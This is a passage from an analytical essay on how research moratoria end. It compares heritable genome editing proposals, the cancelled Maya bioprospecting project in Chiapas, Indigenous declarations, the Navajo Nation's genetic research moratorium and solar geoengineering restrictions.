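Schaefer's main objection is that any fixed number of years is arbitrary. Scientists could not be certain that the technique would still be unfit for patients in five years, so he wanted more flexible rules that could follow the evidence. The number is arbitrary in that no finding about DNA produces it, but how much this matters depends on what happens when the term ends. The second-stage conditions would still prevent premature use if the term were too short. A term that was too long would seriously harm couples who have no other way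 to have a healthy genetic child, though there are probably few of them.

He also warned that a five-year moratorium might suggest that existing national bans would expire in five years, when none had a time limit. The last point is not quite right for the United States, where the main legal barrier expires every year.

Two years later, *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis, Schaefer and colleagues, 2021) argued that a moratorium needs either a fixed term, usually renewable, or an event that ends it. It said that an open-ended moratorium, by definition, "cannot hold". This is reasonable as a claim about how people ought to use the word, but it fails as a prediction, since the suspension of American IVF research held for thirteen years after its review board closed.

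Kaan and colleagues preferred an "informed adaptive consensus", in which scientists, clinicians and others directly involved keep revising a shared view of what is acceptable. Journals, funders, universities and fertility clinics would enforce it by refusing to publish, pay for or offer anything outside it. Such a system could respond to new evidence much faster than a treaty. But it would return the decision largely to the people closest to the science, which is what critics of Asilomar had complained about. It also makes it no clearer when heritable editing would become acceptable.

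### Who can end a voluntary moratorium?

Daley asked in WHYY's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies*, "Who gets to decide how and when to rescind a moratorium?" Berg's colleagues and the flu researchers of 2012 had suspended their own experiments, so they could end those pauses themselves. The 2019 signatories were mostly asking other people to stop. They could withdraw their support, but that would not release any government from its pledge or give any clinic permission to proceed.

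Under the proposal, each government would decide for itself. This answers Daley for a single country, but nobody could end the moratorium worldwide, and a country that ended its own would also end it for anyone able to travel there.

Suppose 50 countries have clinics capable of making an edited baby, and each has a 1% chance per year of withdrawing from the moratorium, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 still observe it is 0.99^250, or about 8%, after five years and below 1% after ten. Each additional country makes the moratorium more fragile because one withdrawal is enough to end it, whereas a suspension that several parties must agree to lift lasts longer with each additional party.

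Governments watch one another, so the real odds are not independent. A first withdrawal could bring enough condemnation to discourage a second, or it could start a competition for patients. The notice period is the best protection the signatories offered against such a competition. It gives other countries about two years to object before a use begins, if the country leaving keeps its promise to wait.

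In theory, an international body with power to lift the moratorium would solve the problem of the first defector, but governments would have to give up control over their own medical rules to create it. Kaan and colleagues think a treaty would fail over the same disagreements that weakened the United Nations declaration on human cloning, and might be out of date before countries ratified it.

### Can anyone observe a societal consensus?

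Researchers can at least partly measure safety by counting unintended changes in an edited embryo and checking for mosaicism, in which only some of its cells carry the edit. But Church pointed out that proving safety would require waiting decades for edited children to grow up. If a moratorium works, no such children are born, so whoever lifts it will have to rely on evidence from animals and laboratory embryos. The 2015 organisers did not say how much of that evidence would be enough.

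The second condition is much harder to check, because someone would have to decide whose agreement counts, what they must agree on, how much agreement is enough and how long it must last. The 2015 organisers specified that the agreement must concern a "proposed application" rather than editing in general. The 2019 signatories specified whose agreement counts by having each country consider its own people. This made the condition easier to apply, but it ignored people elsewhere who would share a gene pool with the edited children's descendants. Neither group said how much agreement would be enough.

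A careful national survey might find that 70% of people support editing to prevent a fatal childhood disease, 15% are unsure and 15% think it wrong in all circumstances. Without misreading the survey, a supporter could call that a broad consensus, and an opponent could reply that a country has not agreed on something that one person in seven rejects outright. If support then fell to 55% after a failed attempt abroad, it would be unclear whether the consensus had ended or had never existed.

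The absence of consensus is easier to see than its presence. Victor Dzau, president of the US National Academy of Medicine, said in 2019 that surveys clearly showed much of the public was not ready for "designer babies", though some people might support preventing a serious disease. A requirement for consensus can therefore justify waiting while everyone can tell it is unmet, but it can fail when opinion is close enough to consensus that it matters whether the requirement has been met.

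Some opponents of heritable genome editing will probably never agree to it. Marcy Darnovsky, who runs the Center for Genetics and Society, a watchdog group, favours a permanent prohibition and hopes that a fair global discussion will persuade more people. If consensus requires the consent of people like her, they can veto any end to the moratorium, making it a ban in practice, whereas if a majority is enough, an ordinary vote in a legislature would do. Both sides can support the phrase "broad societal consensus" because it leaves the required level of agreement open. This makes a statement easier to draft but doesn't help anyone who later has to apply it.

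Kaan and colleagues reject the phrase "broad societal consensus" because it suggests that all of society can take part, when poverty and other circumstances exclude much of the world. Schaefer asks why the moratorium should not also need such a consensus, given that even leading scientists disagree about it. The usual reply is that a moratorium is easier to reverse than an inherited change. Schaefer answers that the risks to society become very large only if editing spreads quickly, and that careful regulation could prevent this. This weakens the argument from social harm but does less to address concern for the edited children themselves.

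Getz and Dellaire suggest building agreement through public participation. Their model is Kevin Esvelt's plan to release mice resistant to Lyme disease on the Massachusetts islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard. Esvelt approached local governments and communities early and helped set up a steering committee with the power to decide. This is a promising model, but it works because a known group of people can say yes or no, so Esvelt did not have to detect a consensus. A country could copy him by naming a procedure, such as a public assessment followed by a parliamentary vote, and treating the result as decisive. People could then see whether the condition had been met, even if many disagreed with the decision.

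The academy leaders' "scientific consensus" is easier to recognise because there are fewer experts and they publish their views, but it covers only safety. The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for both scientific consensus and public support.

### The ten-year call of 2025

On 27 May 2025 three organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing: the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, whose members include biotechnology companies. *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025) traces the statement to a conference of scientists, bioethicists and others in Washington that March. The statement has no legal force, and BioNews describes it as guidance for national legislatures.

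ISCT (2025) gives three reasons for a ten-year moratorium: there is too little evidence of safety, heritable editing would be useful in few cases while other treatments are advancing rapidly, and there is no global ethical consensus. These are reasons to wait, but none of them justifies ten years in particular. A decade might well be enough to improve the editing tools and see what somatic treatments can do. But there is no particular reason to expect a global ethical consensus by 2035, and long-term evidence from edited children could not exist by then unless someone broke the moratorium.

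The three organisations also have little to lose from a long suspension. Their members mostly develop and provide treatments for existing patients, and another scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in that work. Wei Wensheng, a Chinese scientist who signed the 2019 call, had said he wanted to protect somatic therapy from the controversy. The organisations may still be right about the risks, but nobody behind the ten-year call is waiting to resume suspended experiments, as the biologists at Asilomar were, so they don't have the same reason to hurry.

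The term has already become less definite. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026), Smith and Hunt argued against any use for "at least the next 10 years" and reiterated the call for a moratorium until strong ethical, legal and global governance frameworks exist. Ten years from the original call would end in May 2035, while ten years from their article would end in August 2036 at the earliest. They may not have meant to move the date, but a ten-year term will never expire if people restate it each year from the present.

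### A yearly rider and the companies

Congress has blocked heritable editing in the United States since 2015 through a yearly spending rider. Anyone who wants to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the rider forbids the agency to evaluate the request. Unlike the yearly rider on embryo research, which restricts only federal money, this one also stops private companies, because they need the FDA's permission whoever is paying.

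The rider's yearly expiry is formally the clearest end condition of any measure in the dispute, but the rider contains no test of safety or public support. While in force, it prevents the FDA, the agency best placed to judge safety, from reviewing an application. Unlike the old advisory committee, the FDA cannot respond if someone brings a good case. A company with excellent evidence would first have to persuade Congress, which would have to act without the FDA's opinion of that evidence.

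The dispute matters more now that companies want to edit heritable genomes. According to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were reported in 2025 to be considering edited pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. In June 2025, about 100 people met in Berkeley, California, to discuss new reproductive technology, and some were interested in making children smarter and stronger as well as healthier. That interest makes consensus harder to reach, because someone who would accept editing to prevent Tay-Sachs disease may oppose it if they expect enhancement to follow.

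Origin is still at an early stage. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) describes how Origin's scientists take stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases, then test which editing tools might safely correct the faults. None of the main moratorium proposals would stop this laboratory work. Tie argues that embryo editing could spare future generations diseases such as Huntington's and cystic fibrosis, and that it may be time to reconsider the legal barrier. NPR still described making babies this way as illegal in an article updated on 1 October 2026, the first day of the new federal budget year.

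Editing methods have also improved. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this has sometimes caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter. Two studies reported in 2026 used it on very early human embryos with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in the work, said that six years earlier she had thought embryo editing a "non-starter", but that she now considers therapeutic use possible in the future. Chemical & Engineering News was more guarded, reporting in a June headline listed by ISCT that base editing in embryos "fixes some mutations and creates others".

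In November 2025 the three organisations responded to the startups by reaffirming their call. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejects the claim that editing should proceed because "the technology is ready" and asks for enforceable global governance. The startups may produce data that make this claim harder to dismiss. If they do so while the rider is still in force, the first regulator able to evaluate the data will be in another country.

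## Plant-medicine research in Chiapas and Indigenous calls for moratoria

Ethnobiologists study how people know and use the plants and animals around them, so unlike the biologists at Asilomar, they depend on other people for much of what they study. A healer who knows which bark settles a stomach can save a chemist years of testing plants at random. Bioprospecting, the search for useful compounds or genes in living things, often starts from such knowledge. In 1998, Lopeti Senituli, director of the Pacific Concerns Resource Centre, wrote in Tok Blong Pasifik, a Canadian magazine about the Pacific, that an estimated 75% of plant-derived prescription drugs came from earlier Indigenous use. He was campaigning on the issue and gave no source for the figure.

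Foreign collectors had long treated wild plants as a common heritage, free to anyone. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each state's right to regulate access and charge for it. *The Globalization of Traditional Medicine in Northern Peru* reports that few of the 178 signatory nations passed laws requiring outsiders to share the benefits. Under the convention's guidelines, researchers also need prior informed consent, which means that people are told what the work involves and what might come of it, and agree before it starts. But when hundreds of villages use the same plant, it is hard to say whose consent is enough. A dispute over that question stopped a large research project in the highlands of Chiapas, in southern Mexico.

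### The Maya project and what it offered

The Maya International Cooperative Biodiversity Group was a five-year, $2.5 million project announced in 1998. It was one of several in Asia, Africa and Latin America that combined bioprospecting with conservation and economic development. The US National Institutes of Health, National Science Foundation and Department of Agriculture funded it, according to Belejack's *Bio "Gold" Rush in Chiapas on Hold*. The partners were the University of Georgia, a public research institute in Chiapas called Ecosur, and Molecular Nature Limited, a small Welsh company.

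Brent Berlin, who directed the project, and his wife Elois Ann Berlin were anthropologists at the University of Georgia who had worked in Chiapas for about 40 years. They first applied for the grant in 1992 but failed, mainly because they had no company that could analyse plants on the scale they proposed. The grant therefore almost required the commercial partner that later drew much criticism.

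According to *Learning from the Past* (Shebitz and Oviedo, 2018), the project's researchers planned to look for compounds in medicinal plants that might improve people's health and the incomes of the Maya, survey the plants of each highland municipality, and build a modern laboratory where local scientists could train. If a drug ever earned royalties, the three partners and a new Maya trust called Promaya would each receive a quarter. Participating communities would choose Promaya's members, who could spend its share on things like herbal gardens and scholarships.

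Berlin thought the chance of finding and patenting a drug was exceedingly remote. When people asked what the communities would gain, he pointed instead to the training of some 25 Maya in laboratory and transcription work and to about $80,000 of equipment donated to Ecosur. The royalty plan was fairly generous, offering a quarter of any royalties, but there would probably never be any. The equipment was worth about 3% of the project's budget.

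The researchers did more than most to obtain consent. They put on a play in local languages about the project's purpose and laboratory methods, and invited leaders from 47 communities to watch it and tour Ecosur's laboratories and gardens. The leaders took home written summaries in Spanish and their own language, and their communities discussed the proposal in assemblies. Shebitz and Oviedo report that 46 of the 47 agreed. The signatories ranged from heads of households to elected leaders, depending on local custom.

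Fieldwork began in earnest in the summer of 1999, before the Promaya trust existed. According to Belejack, the teams collected more than 35,000 plants between June and November under a permit Ecosur already held for scientific collecting. The project needed separate permission to test the plants for use as drugs.

### From an "active moratorium" to a cancellation

Compitch, a council of traditional healers and midwives in Chiapas, led the opposition. Its members included herbalists, bonesetters and healers who listen to a patient's pulse. Soon after the 1998 announcement, Indigenous healers asked who would benefit and who represented the Maya. ETC Group's *US Government's $2.5 Million Biopiracy Project in Mexico Cancelled* (2001) describes two years of intense opposition before the project ended in November 2001, which puts the start of the campaign at about late 1999.

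By the autumn of 2000, Compitch was demanding an "active moratorium". Its main foreign ally was RAFI, the Canadian advocacy group that later renamed itself the ETC Group and campaigned against climate engineering. RAFI's *Call to Dialogue or Call to 911?* (2000) explains that the project would shut down, at least temporarily, to allow full consultation of the diverse communities of Chiapas, on a timetable that had to suit the communities and not companies. RAFI did not say who would organise the consultation, who would pay for it or how anyone would know that it was complete. These were large omissions, because about 900,000 Maya lived in some 8,000 highland villages.

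The two sides confronted each other that October in Athens, Georgia, at an international congress of ethnobiologists that Berlin had organised. The hosts had planned for a group of academics and Indigenous leaders to adopt a declaration on good practice, but the Indigenous leaders rejected the draft. Alejandro Argumedo, a Quechua from Peru who headed the Indigenous Peoples Biodiversity Network, compared bioprospecting to catching robbers in your house who then offer to share what is in the bag. He said the conditions for fair bioprospecting did not exist.

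Mexican officials had already blocked the search for drugs by turning down the project's application in September 2000. Environmental officials also decided not to issue permits for collecting any specimens, even for basic science. In October, Ecosur put the project on hold and said it would not reapply without both clear and firm regulations on bioprospecting and a representative Indigenous political organisation with which to negotiate research agreements.

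The Berlins spent much of 2001 trying to save the project. Mexico had a new president and Chiapas had a new Indigenous governor, which gave them some hope, but talks brokered by federal environmental officials went badly. At the governor's request, Berlin redesigned the project. He dropped the search for drugs and proposed to spend the remaining money on working out how to get prior informed consent in Mexico, with workshops on environmental policy for the Maya. NIH was willing to fund the new version.

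This was close to the consultation Compitch had asked for, but Compitch rejected it immediately. Its secretary, the herbalist Antonio Pérez Méndez, saw the new plan as another attempt to rob the Maya of their plants. Compitch also feared that training run by Berlin would end in a confrontation between communities. By then, Compitch cared at least as much about who ran the consultation as about whether one took place. ICT, a Native American news outlet, called the project "not so horribly designed" but said its leaders had made their concessions too late.

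Ecosur withdrew in the autumn of 2001, despite last-minute appeals from the state government and the US Embassy. On 8 November the US government confirmed that the project was over. The hold had lasted about a year and ended with neither condition met. Pérez Méndez then called for a moratorium on all "biopiracy projects" in Mexico, so that Indigenous communities could discuss the issue and propose their own ways of using their resources and knowledge. Prominent Mexican academics and the Zapatistas, the rebel movement that had risen up in Chiapas in 1994, also supported a moratorium on bioprospecting. Its end was no more clearly defined than that of the moratorium Compitch had sought for the Maya project.

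### Two conditions that nobody had to meet

Ecosur had good reason to ask for clearer rules, since an institute could evidently believe it was following the rules and later find out that its contract was void. Mexico's national university had made a separate bioprospecting agreement with Diversa, a biotechnology company in San Diego, and the federal environmental prosecutor had declared it invalid because the university had no authority to make it.

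However, only legislators and federal officials, not Ecosur, could write the rules, and they had no deadline or duty to do so. As with the missing ethics board in the United States, the suspension would last until someone else acted. When Ecosur withdrew, its director, Pablo Liedo, urged the government, academics and Indigenous organisations to define a legal framework.

In 2001, Mexico's Congress passed a weakened version of an Indigenous rights bill that the government had negotiated with the Zapatistas in 1996. The law left out a provision on communal ownership of natural resources. That provision could have helped establish who had the right to make an agreement over a plant. The Zapatistas denounced the law, and the Chiapas legislature rejected it.

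A representative Indigenous organisation was even harder to establish, because people who disagreed about the project all had to accept it. One participating community formed its own organisation, but opponents accused Berlin of promoting a rival Indigenous group to serve his own ends. They would probably have said the same of any body the researchers helped to create, and after the 2001 law many would have distrusted one that the government created. Compitch could have tried to organise one itself, but it wanted the project stopped, and the project stayed stopped while no such body existed.

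Evidence about what has happened since is weak. In 2018, Shebitz and Oviedo still gave Mexico as an example of a country without laws protecting Indigenous communities' traditional knowledge, but their sources for this dated from 2007 and 2010. They also described the highlands as lacking local authorities who could speak for every member of a community. Even if Mexican law has improved, nobody has had to decide whether it meets Ecosur's conditions, because Ecosur set them for a single project that no longer exists.

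### Whose consent counts

The Berlins believed that outsiders had overruled the communities. In *Community Autonomy and the Maya ICBG Project in Chiapas, Mexico*, they argue that international, national and local law recognise a community's right to grant access to its own resources, including for commercial use, in return for a fair share of the benefits. In their view, campaigning organisations had no legitimate authority to speak for the highland communities but had enough access to the press and the Internet to pass as their representatives. The communities that had agreed to the project lost it as a result. The Berlins called the highland Maya "the real losers", once again denied a part in decisions about a changing world.

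The researchers lost the chance to use the donated equipment to start a regional natural-products industry. Luis García, an Ecosur agronomist, had hoped the research would lead to alternatives to chemical pesticides. Rafael Alarcón, a doctor who advised Compitch, thought the project had the wrong priorities. He said new plant-based drugs might be wonderful for treating cancer, but his patients in Chiapas suffered mostly from the respiratory and stomach diseases of poverty.

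Compitch and its allies objected to how the project had obtained consent. They said that the researchers had taken samples before anyone signed, that the play left out possible wider effects of the research, and that the researchers should have approached families through official assemblies instead of theatre. Shebitz and Oviedo's account of community assemblies seems to conflict with the last complaint. Compitch and its allies also argued that no single community had the right to license knowledge and plants that many communities shared, an objection that would have applied even if the consent process had been perfect.

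RAFI illustrated how common such sharing was with the "wish book" of plants kept by Shaman Pharmaceuticals, a company that looked for drugs in traditional medicine. In the early 1990s, each plant in the book was used by an average of three Indigenous cultures, often spread over as many as eight countries. RAFI wanted bioprospectors to reach agreement with every community concerned before going ahead. It also argued that people cannot give proper consent while civil strife or natural disaster disrupts their usual ways of making decisions, as the conflict in Chiapas had.

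Requiring every community to agree would stop almost any project. Suppose 100 communities use a plant and each independently has a 46-in-47 chance of agreeing, the rate the researchers achieved. The chance that all 100 agree is only about 12%. Letting any one community license the plant would make permission too easy to get, because a company could keep asking until one agreed. Even if each community had only a 5% chance of agreeing, the chance of at least one agreeing would still be over 99%.

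Ecosur's request for an organisation that could decide for all of them, for example by majority vote, made sense because it would avoid both problems. Without one, neither side could convincingly claim to represent the highlands. The 46 communities were a tiny part of the Maya population, and Compitch was a council of healers and midwives that nobody had elected to speak for 8,000 villages.

I think the Berlins had the better case on the plant surveys, and Compitch on patents. A village can reasonably let botanists collect on its own land even if a neighbouring village objects, but a patent on a use both villages know could affect the neighbour too. The project's defenders distinguished scientific collecting from drug testing, but their opponents either ignored the distinction or thought it made no difference. A moratorium limited to drug testing might have let the surveys continue while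 people argued about the patents. But by late 2000 each side was questioning the other's honesty, and it is hard to imagine Compitch accepting such a limited moratorium.

### Why a similar project in Peru survived

The same US programme funded a project with the Aguaruna people of Peru. Rosenthal (2006), in *Politics, Culture, and Governance in the Development of Prior Informed Consent*, asks why that project survived when the later, more sophisticated project in Mexico, which arguably offered communities better opportunities, did not.

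The projects in Peru and Chiapas both had trouble identifying who could properly represent community interests, and campaigning organisations tried to stop both, although many of the communities that researchers approached were interested. The researchers in Peru built credible working partnerships and finished the project, while those in Chiapas became stuck defending how they had obtained consent. Opposition alone does not explain this difference, and Rosenthal looks for the reasons in culture, politics and local governance.

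This suggests that the play, the translations and the signed agreements mattered less than whether the researchers had a partner whose word other people would accept. A better consent form could not have provided such a partner in Chiapas. Ecosur's demand for a representative organisation also seems well chosen in this light, even though Ecosur had no means of satisfying it. Two projects can't prove much, since Peru and Chiapas differed in many ways, but the Peruvian project is evidence that people could sometimes settle the question of representation while research continued.

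### The Mataatua and Suva declarations

Indigenous representatives had been calling for wider moratoria since before the Maya project began. In June 1993 the nine tribes of Mataatua, in New Zealand, hosted a conference of more than 150 delegates from fourteen countries. On the last day the delegates passed *The Mataatua Declaration on Cultural and Intellectual Property Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (1993). It calls for a moratorium on any further commercialisation of Indigenous medicinal plants and human genetic materials "until indigenous communities have developed appropriate protection mechanisms".

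This end condition has no date and no test for appropriate protection, but the delegates said who should develop the protection. They also gave Indigenous peoples tasks that included defining their own intellectual property, writing a code of ethics for outsiders who record their knowledge, and setting up a body to monitor commercial use. They asked governments and international agencies for extra money to carry out the recommendations. The people who wanted the moratorium would therefore do much of the work needed to end it, and could judge for themselves when they had done enough.

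The delegates set a stricter condition for the Human Genome Diversity Project, a plan to study genetic variation among the world's peoples. They wanted it to halt until Indigenous peoples had "thoroughly discussed, understood and approved" its implications. Because this condition required approval as well as discussion, a refusal could make the halt permanent. The delegates did not say how many peoples had to approve, or whether one refusal would keep the project stopped.

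A regional consultation in Suva, Fiji, made a similar call in April 1995. Its final statement, reprinted in Tok Blong Pasifik, calls for a moratorium on bioprospecting in the Pacific and urges Indigenous peoples not to cooperate with it "until appropriate protection mechanisms are in place". Unlike the Mataatua call, this clause does not specify who had to put the protection in place. The participants also wanted a clear definition of bioprospecting that excluded Indigenous peoples' customary harvesting, and proposed a treaty making the Pacific a zone free of patents on living things.

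The request not to cooperate gave the Suva moratorium some force without any government's help, because bioprospectors can't get a healer's knowledge unless the healer shares it. But the request could do little to protect plants that outsiders could collect themselves. India Environment Portal reported at the time that scientists at the University of the South Pacific feared uncontrolled collecting of Fiji's marine life, because the country had no law to prevent it. Three years later, Senituli still described the Pacific as "open season". Few countries regulated the removal of samples, and those that did failed to enforce their rules. He thought the regional intergovernmental bodies lacked either the political will or the money to make the issue a priority.

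The protection took so long partly because ordinary patent law is a poor fit for this kind of knowledge. A patent rewards a new invention and usually belongs to an individual or a company, while traditional medicine is old and held in common. Many Indigenous communities also object to anyone owning a form of life. Kava, a plant that Pacific islanders have cultivated for thousands of years and drink on ceremonial occasions, is one example. According to Tok Blong Pasifik, companies had obtained foreign patents on kava-based medicines without consulting Pacific countries or communities, and were paying them no royalties.

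### The Navajo Nation's moratorium since 2002

The Navajo Nation, in the southwestern United States, could impose its own moratorium because its government has authority over research on its land. In August 2001 its health committee directed the Nation's research review board to prohibit genetic studies until there was a policy on them. A formal moratorium followed in 2002. In *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, Claw, Dundas and colleagues (2021) give reasons including past exploitation and the resulting distrust, limited expertise and resources, and the lack of a genetics policy.

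The moratorium applies until the Nation's code on health research "is amended and approved by the Navajo Nation Council", according to the 2002 resolution as quoted in a later bill, *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services and Naabik’íyáti’* (2024). Anyone can check whether the code has been amended, and the Nation can amend it without another government's permission. However, the condition does not specify what the amendment must contain. The code was amended and renamed in 2002, but the moratorium stayed in force, so Navajo leaders have evidently understood the condition to require new rules on genetics.

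*Why the Navajo Nation Banned Genetic Research* gives the case of Carletta Tilousi, a member of the neighbouring Havasupai tribe, as part of the reason the Navajo moratorium continued. From 1990 to 1994, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from about 400 members of her tribe, who believed it was for diabetes research. The consent form referred broadly to "behavioral/medical disorders". According to *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, scientists later used the samples, without the tribe's knowledge, to study migration, mental health and alcoholism. Tilousi found out when she attended a dissertation presentation in 2003, after the Navajo moratorium had begun.

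Opinion seemed to be shifting by August 2017, when policymakers, researchers and community members met in Albuquerque. The Navajo Times article *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research* reported near consensus, even among medicine men, for allowing genetic research. In February 2018, nearly sixteen years after the moratorium began, a committee of the Navajo Nation Council set up a working group to develop a policy and the necessary amendments.

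The group held meetings, conferences and training sessions until the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted its work in 2020. It resumed in late 2021 and published a survey of Navajo community members that December. By April 2024 it was discussing a draft policy statement and amendments to the code. The bill introduced that November proposed to recognise the statement and re-establish the group. *Navajo data sovereignty has its roots in a native seed bank* reports that the statement was adopted in 2024. In the statement, the Nation claims ownership of whatever comes from genetic research with Navajo participants and the right to decide when to share data. The policy covers plants, animals and ecosystems as well as people, so it addresses some of the same concerns as the Mataatua and Suva declarations.

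The statement did not lift the moratorium. The Council still has to amend the code, and the 2024 bill instructed the working group to continue until it does. The group must also report to the Council's health committee twice a year, so it regularly has to explain what remains unfinished.

Progress has still been slow. The Navajo Nation Council's *Proposed Agenda of the Genetics Policy Development Working Group* (2026), for a meeting on 6 March, lists "initial work plans moving forward" as new business. It lists no name for five of the group's fourteen seats, including those for a medicine person and three community representatives. One of the health department's seats was also unfilled on the Navajo Nation Council's *Genetics Policy Development Working Group Mtg Agenda* (2025), from the previous September. Members serve only until the next Council takes office, due in early 2027, so the group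 may soon have to be reappointed. The Nation is not known to have lifted the moratorium since March.

The delay also has disadvantages for Navajo people. Some of their health problems may have genetic causes, and *Perspectives on Genetic Research* reports that Indigenous people make up less than 0.05% of those represented in genetic research worldwide. Treatments based on such research may suit them less well. *Genetic Research Involving Navajo People* concludes that the moratorium has effectively protected citizens from potential harm. That is plausible after the Havasupai case, but nobody can count the misuses a moratorium prevented or the treatments it delayed.

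### Why a people may leave the end open

Someone can refuse to take part in a medical study for a bad reason, or for none, without saying when they will change their mind, and their refusal does not expire. Indigenous peoples who suspend research on their bodies, plants or knowledge claim a similar right as a group. At Suva, the participants said they were willing to share their knowledge "provided we determine when, where and how it is used". Automatic permission after a set date would take that decision away from them.

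The usual argument for a deadline assumes that researchers can reasonably expect to resume their work. A virologist whose grant has stopped can fairly ask the government when it will decide. An outside geneticist has a much weaker complaint against the Navajo Nation, since the Nation never owed anyone access to its citizens' DNA. The Navajo would also share in most of the benefits that a long moratorium gives up, so their leaders have their own reason to end it when they think the protection is good enough.

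Deadlines can also weaken the side that needs more time. If a moratorium lapsed after five years unless communities agreed on new rules, a company could wait five years and benefit from any disagreement among them. Without a deadline, the company has to offer terms that communities will accept. This matters most when a company with lawyers and laboratories is negotiating with scattered villages, many of them poor.

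Self-government is a good reason to leave a moratorium open-ended only if the people who decide can speak for those affected. Navajo voters elect their Council and can replace members who handle the moratorium badly, whereas nobody in the 46 highland communities could vote out Compitch or RAFI. Even an elected government can overrule a minority, such as a Navajo family that has a rare inherited disease and would gladly join a study. That family would benefit from a twice-yearly report and a vote by a set date on whether to continue the moratorium. Neither would give outsiders a right of access, because the Council could still vote to keep the moratorium.

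A people also cannot control access to a plant that grows outside its territory. RAFI pointed out that people in Madagascar recognised the medical uses of the rosy periwinkle, but companies obtained the compounds from plants in Jamaica and the Philippines. Even if a people keeps its moratorium in place indefinitely, it can lose its bargaining power once someone publishes the plant's uses.

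## Solar geoengineering: restrictions without a condition for lifting them

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. In the most discussed method, aircraft would spray sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it would form a haze like the one a large volcanic eruption leaves. Another method is to brighten clouds over the ocean with sea spray. Herzog and Parson, who developed their account of moratoria for this field, write that some of these methods could cool the Earth within a year or so, and very cheaply. But they would correct changes in rainfall only roughly, and would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic.

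The haze would also need constant replenishing. If spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return quickly, an effect known as termination shock. Mulugetta, Bhebhe and Hällström, who oppose the technology, call this a nightmare scenario in *Solar Geoengineering Is a Dangerous Distraction*. They add that climate models have long indicated that spraying could alter the Indian monsoon and bring more droughts to the Sahel.

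Research on solar geoengineering ranges from computer models to outdoor experiments. A small experiment might release a little material to see how the particles form and spread, with no measurable effect on the climate. Deployment means releasing enough to cool the planet. No sharp line separates deployment from a very large experiment, because testing how the climate responds requires changing it.

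### The 2010 biodiversity decision

In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) adopted guidance on geoengineering, which is reproduced in the CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*. The guidance covers large-scale removal of carbon from the air as well as methods that reflect sunlight. Under the guidance, governments should ensure that, in the absence of global, transparent and effective controls, no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place "until there is an adequate scientific basis" for it and appropriate consideration of the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks.

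This condition for lifting the restrictions has three parts: controls, science and attention to risk. The sentence does not make clear whether global controls alone or the science alone would be enough. The parties also did not choose anyone to judge whether the condition had been met.

The guidance exempts small-scale scientific studies "in a controlled setting" if they are needed to gather specific data and researchers have first thoroughly assessed the possible environmental effects. Josh Horton, in SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, reads the exemption as covering small outdoor experiments. This is more natural than a strict reading that limits "controlled setting" to a laboratory, since an indoor study hardly needs an environmental assessment.

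None of this is binding. The parties invited governments "to consider" the guidance according to their national circumstances and priorities. Horton wrote in 2025 that no country had adopted the moratorium the guidance describes.

Later meetings reaffirmed the guidance but made no progress towards ending it. In 2012 the parties noted that no geoengineering method yet met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability, that global controls did not exist, and that there was "no common understanding" of where to put them. There is still no agreement on which organisation should regulate geoengineering, whereas the American Ethics Advisory Board at least operated for three years before it closed.

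The 2012 meeting also asked governments to report what they had done under the guidance. After two reminders from the secretariat, in 2013 and 2015, only Estonia, Britain, France, Canada and Bolivia had replied. In their next decision on the subject, reproduced in the United Nations treaty database InforMEA, the parties noted that "very few Parties responded". They reaffirmed the guidance again in 2024.

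### The Non-Use Agreement

In 2022 a group of academics proposed the much stricter International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering. Governments that signed would prohibit outdoor experiments, patents, public funding of research, and deployment, including deployment of technology developed by others. They would also oppose treating solar geoengineering as a policy option in international bodies. Privately funded computer modelling could continue, but much climate modelling depends on public money.

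The proposal does not specify what date, evidence or procedure would end the agreement. The agreement's duration "would remain open to political debate and further decision-making", according to a passage quoted by SRM360. Its core, however, is a mutual assurance that the signatories will not develop or deploy the technology in the future.

The non-governmental Climate Overshoot Commission and the European Commission's chief scientific advisers have since also proposed moratoria. The advisers proposed one measure for the European Union and another for the world.

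| Measure | Small outdoor experiments | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity guidance, 2010 | Allowed, after assessment | Adequate science, consideration of risks, global controls |
| Non-Use Agreement, proposed 2022 | Prohibited | None |
| Overshoot Commission's moratorium, proposed 2023 | Allowed | Strong science and adequate governance |
| EU-wide moratorium, proposed 2024 | Allowed, with regulation | Scientific and political consensus |
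| Global non-deployment agreement, proposed 2024 | Allowed, with controls | None |

### Does silence about the end make it a ban?

Horton argues that a moratorium may amount to a ban if nobody can meet the conditions for lifting it, and that the Non-Use Agreement has no such conditions. He therefore classes it as a de facto ban, though its supporters do not call it one.

His own comparison complicates this, because he lists the European advisers' global agreement among the moratoria even though it has no condition for lifting it either. The more important difference is probably scope. Under the advisers' plan, scientists could keep running small experiments and governments could keep discussing the results, so someone might later make a case for changing the rules. The Non-Use Agreement would restrict the research and also keep the subject off the agenda of the bodies where a government would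 make that case. Its signatories could still change their minds, but they would have little new information to prompt them to do so.

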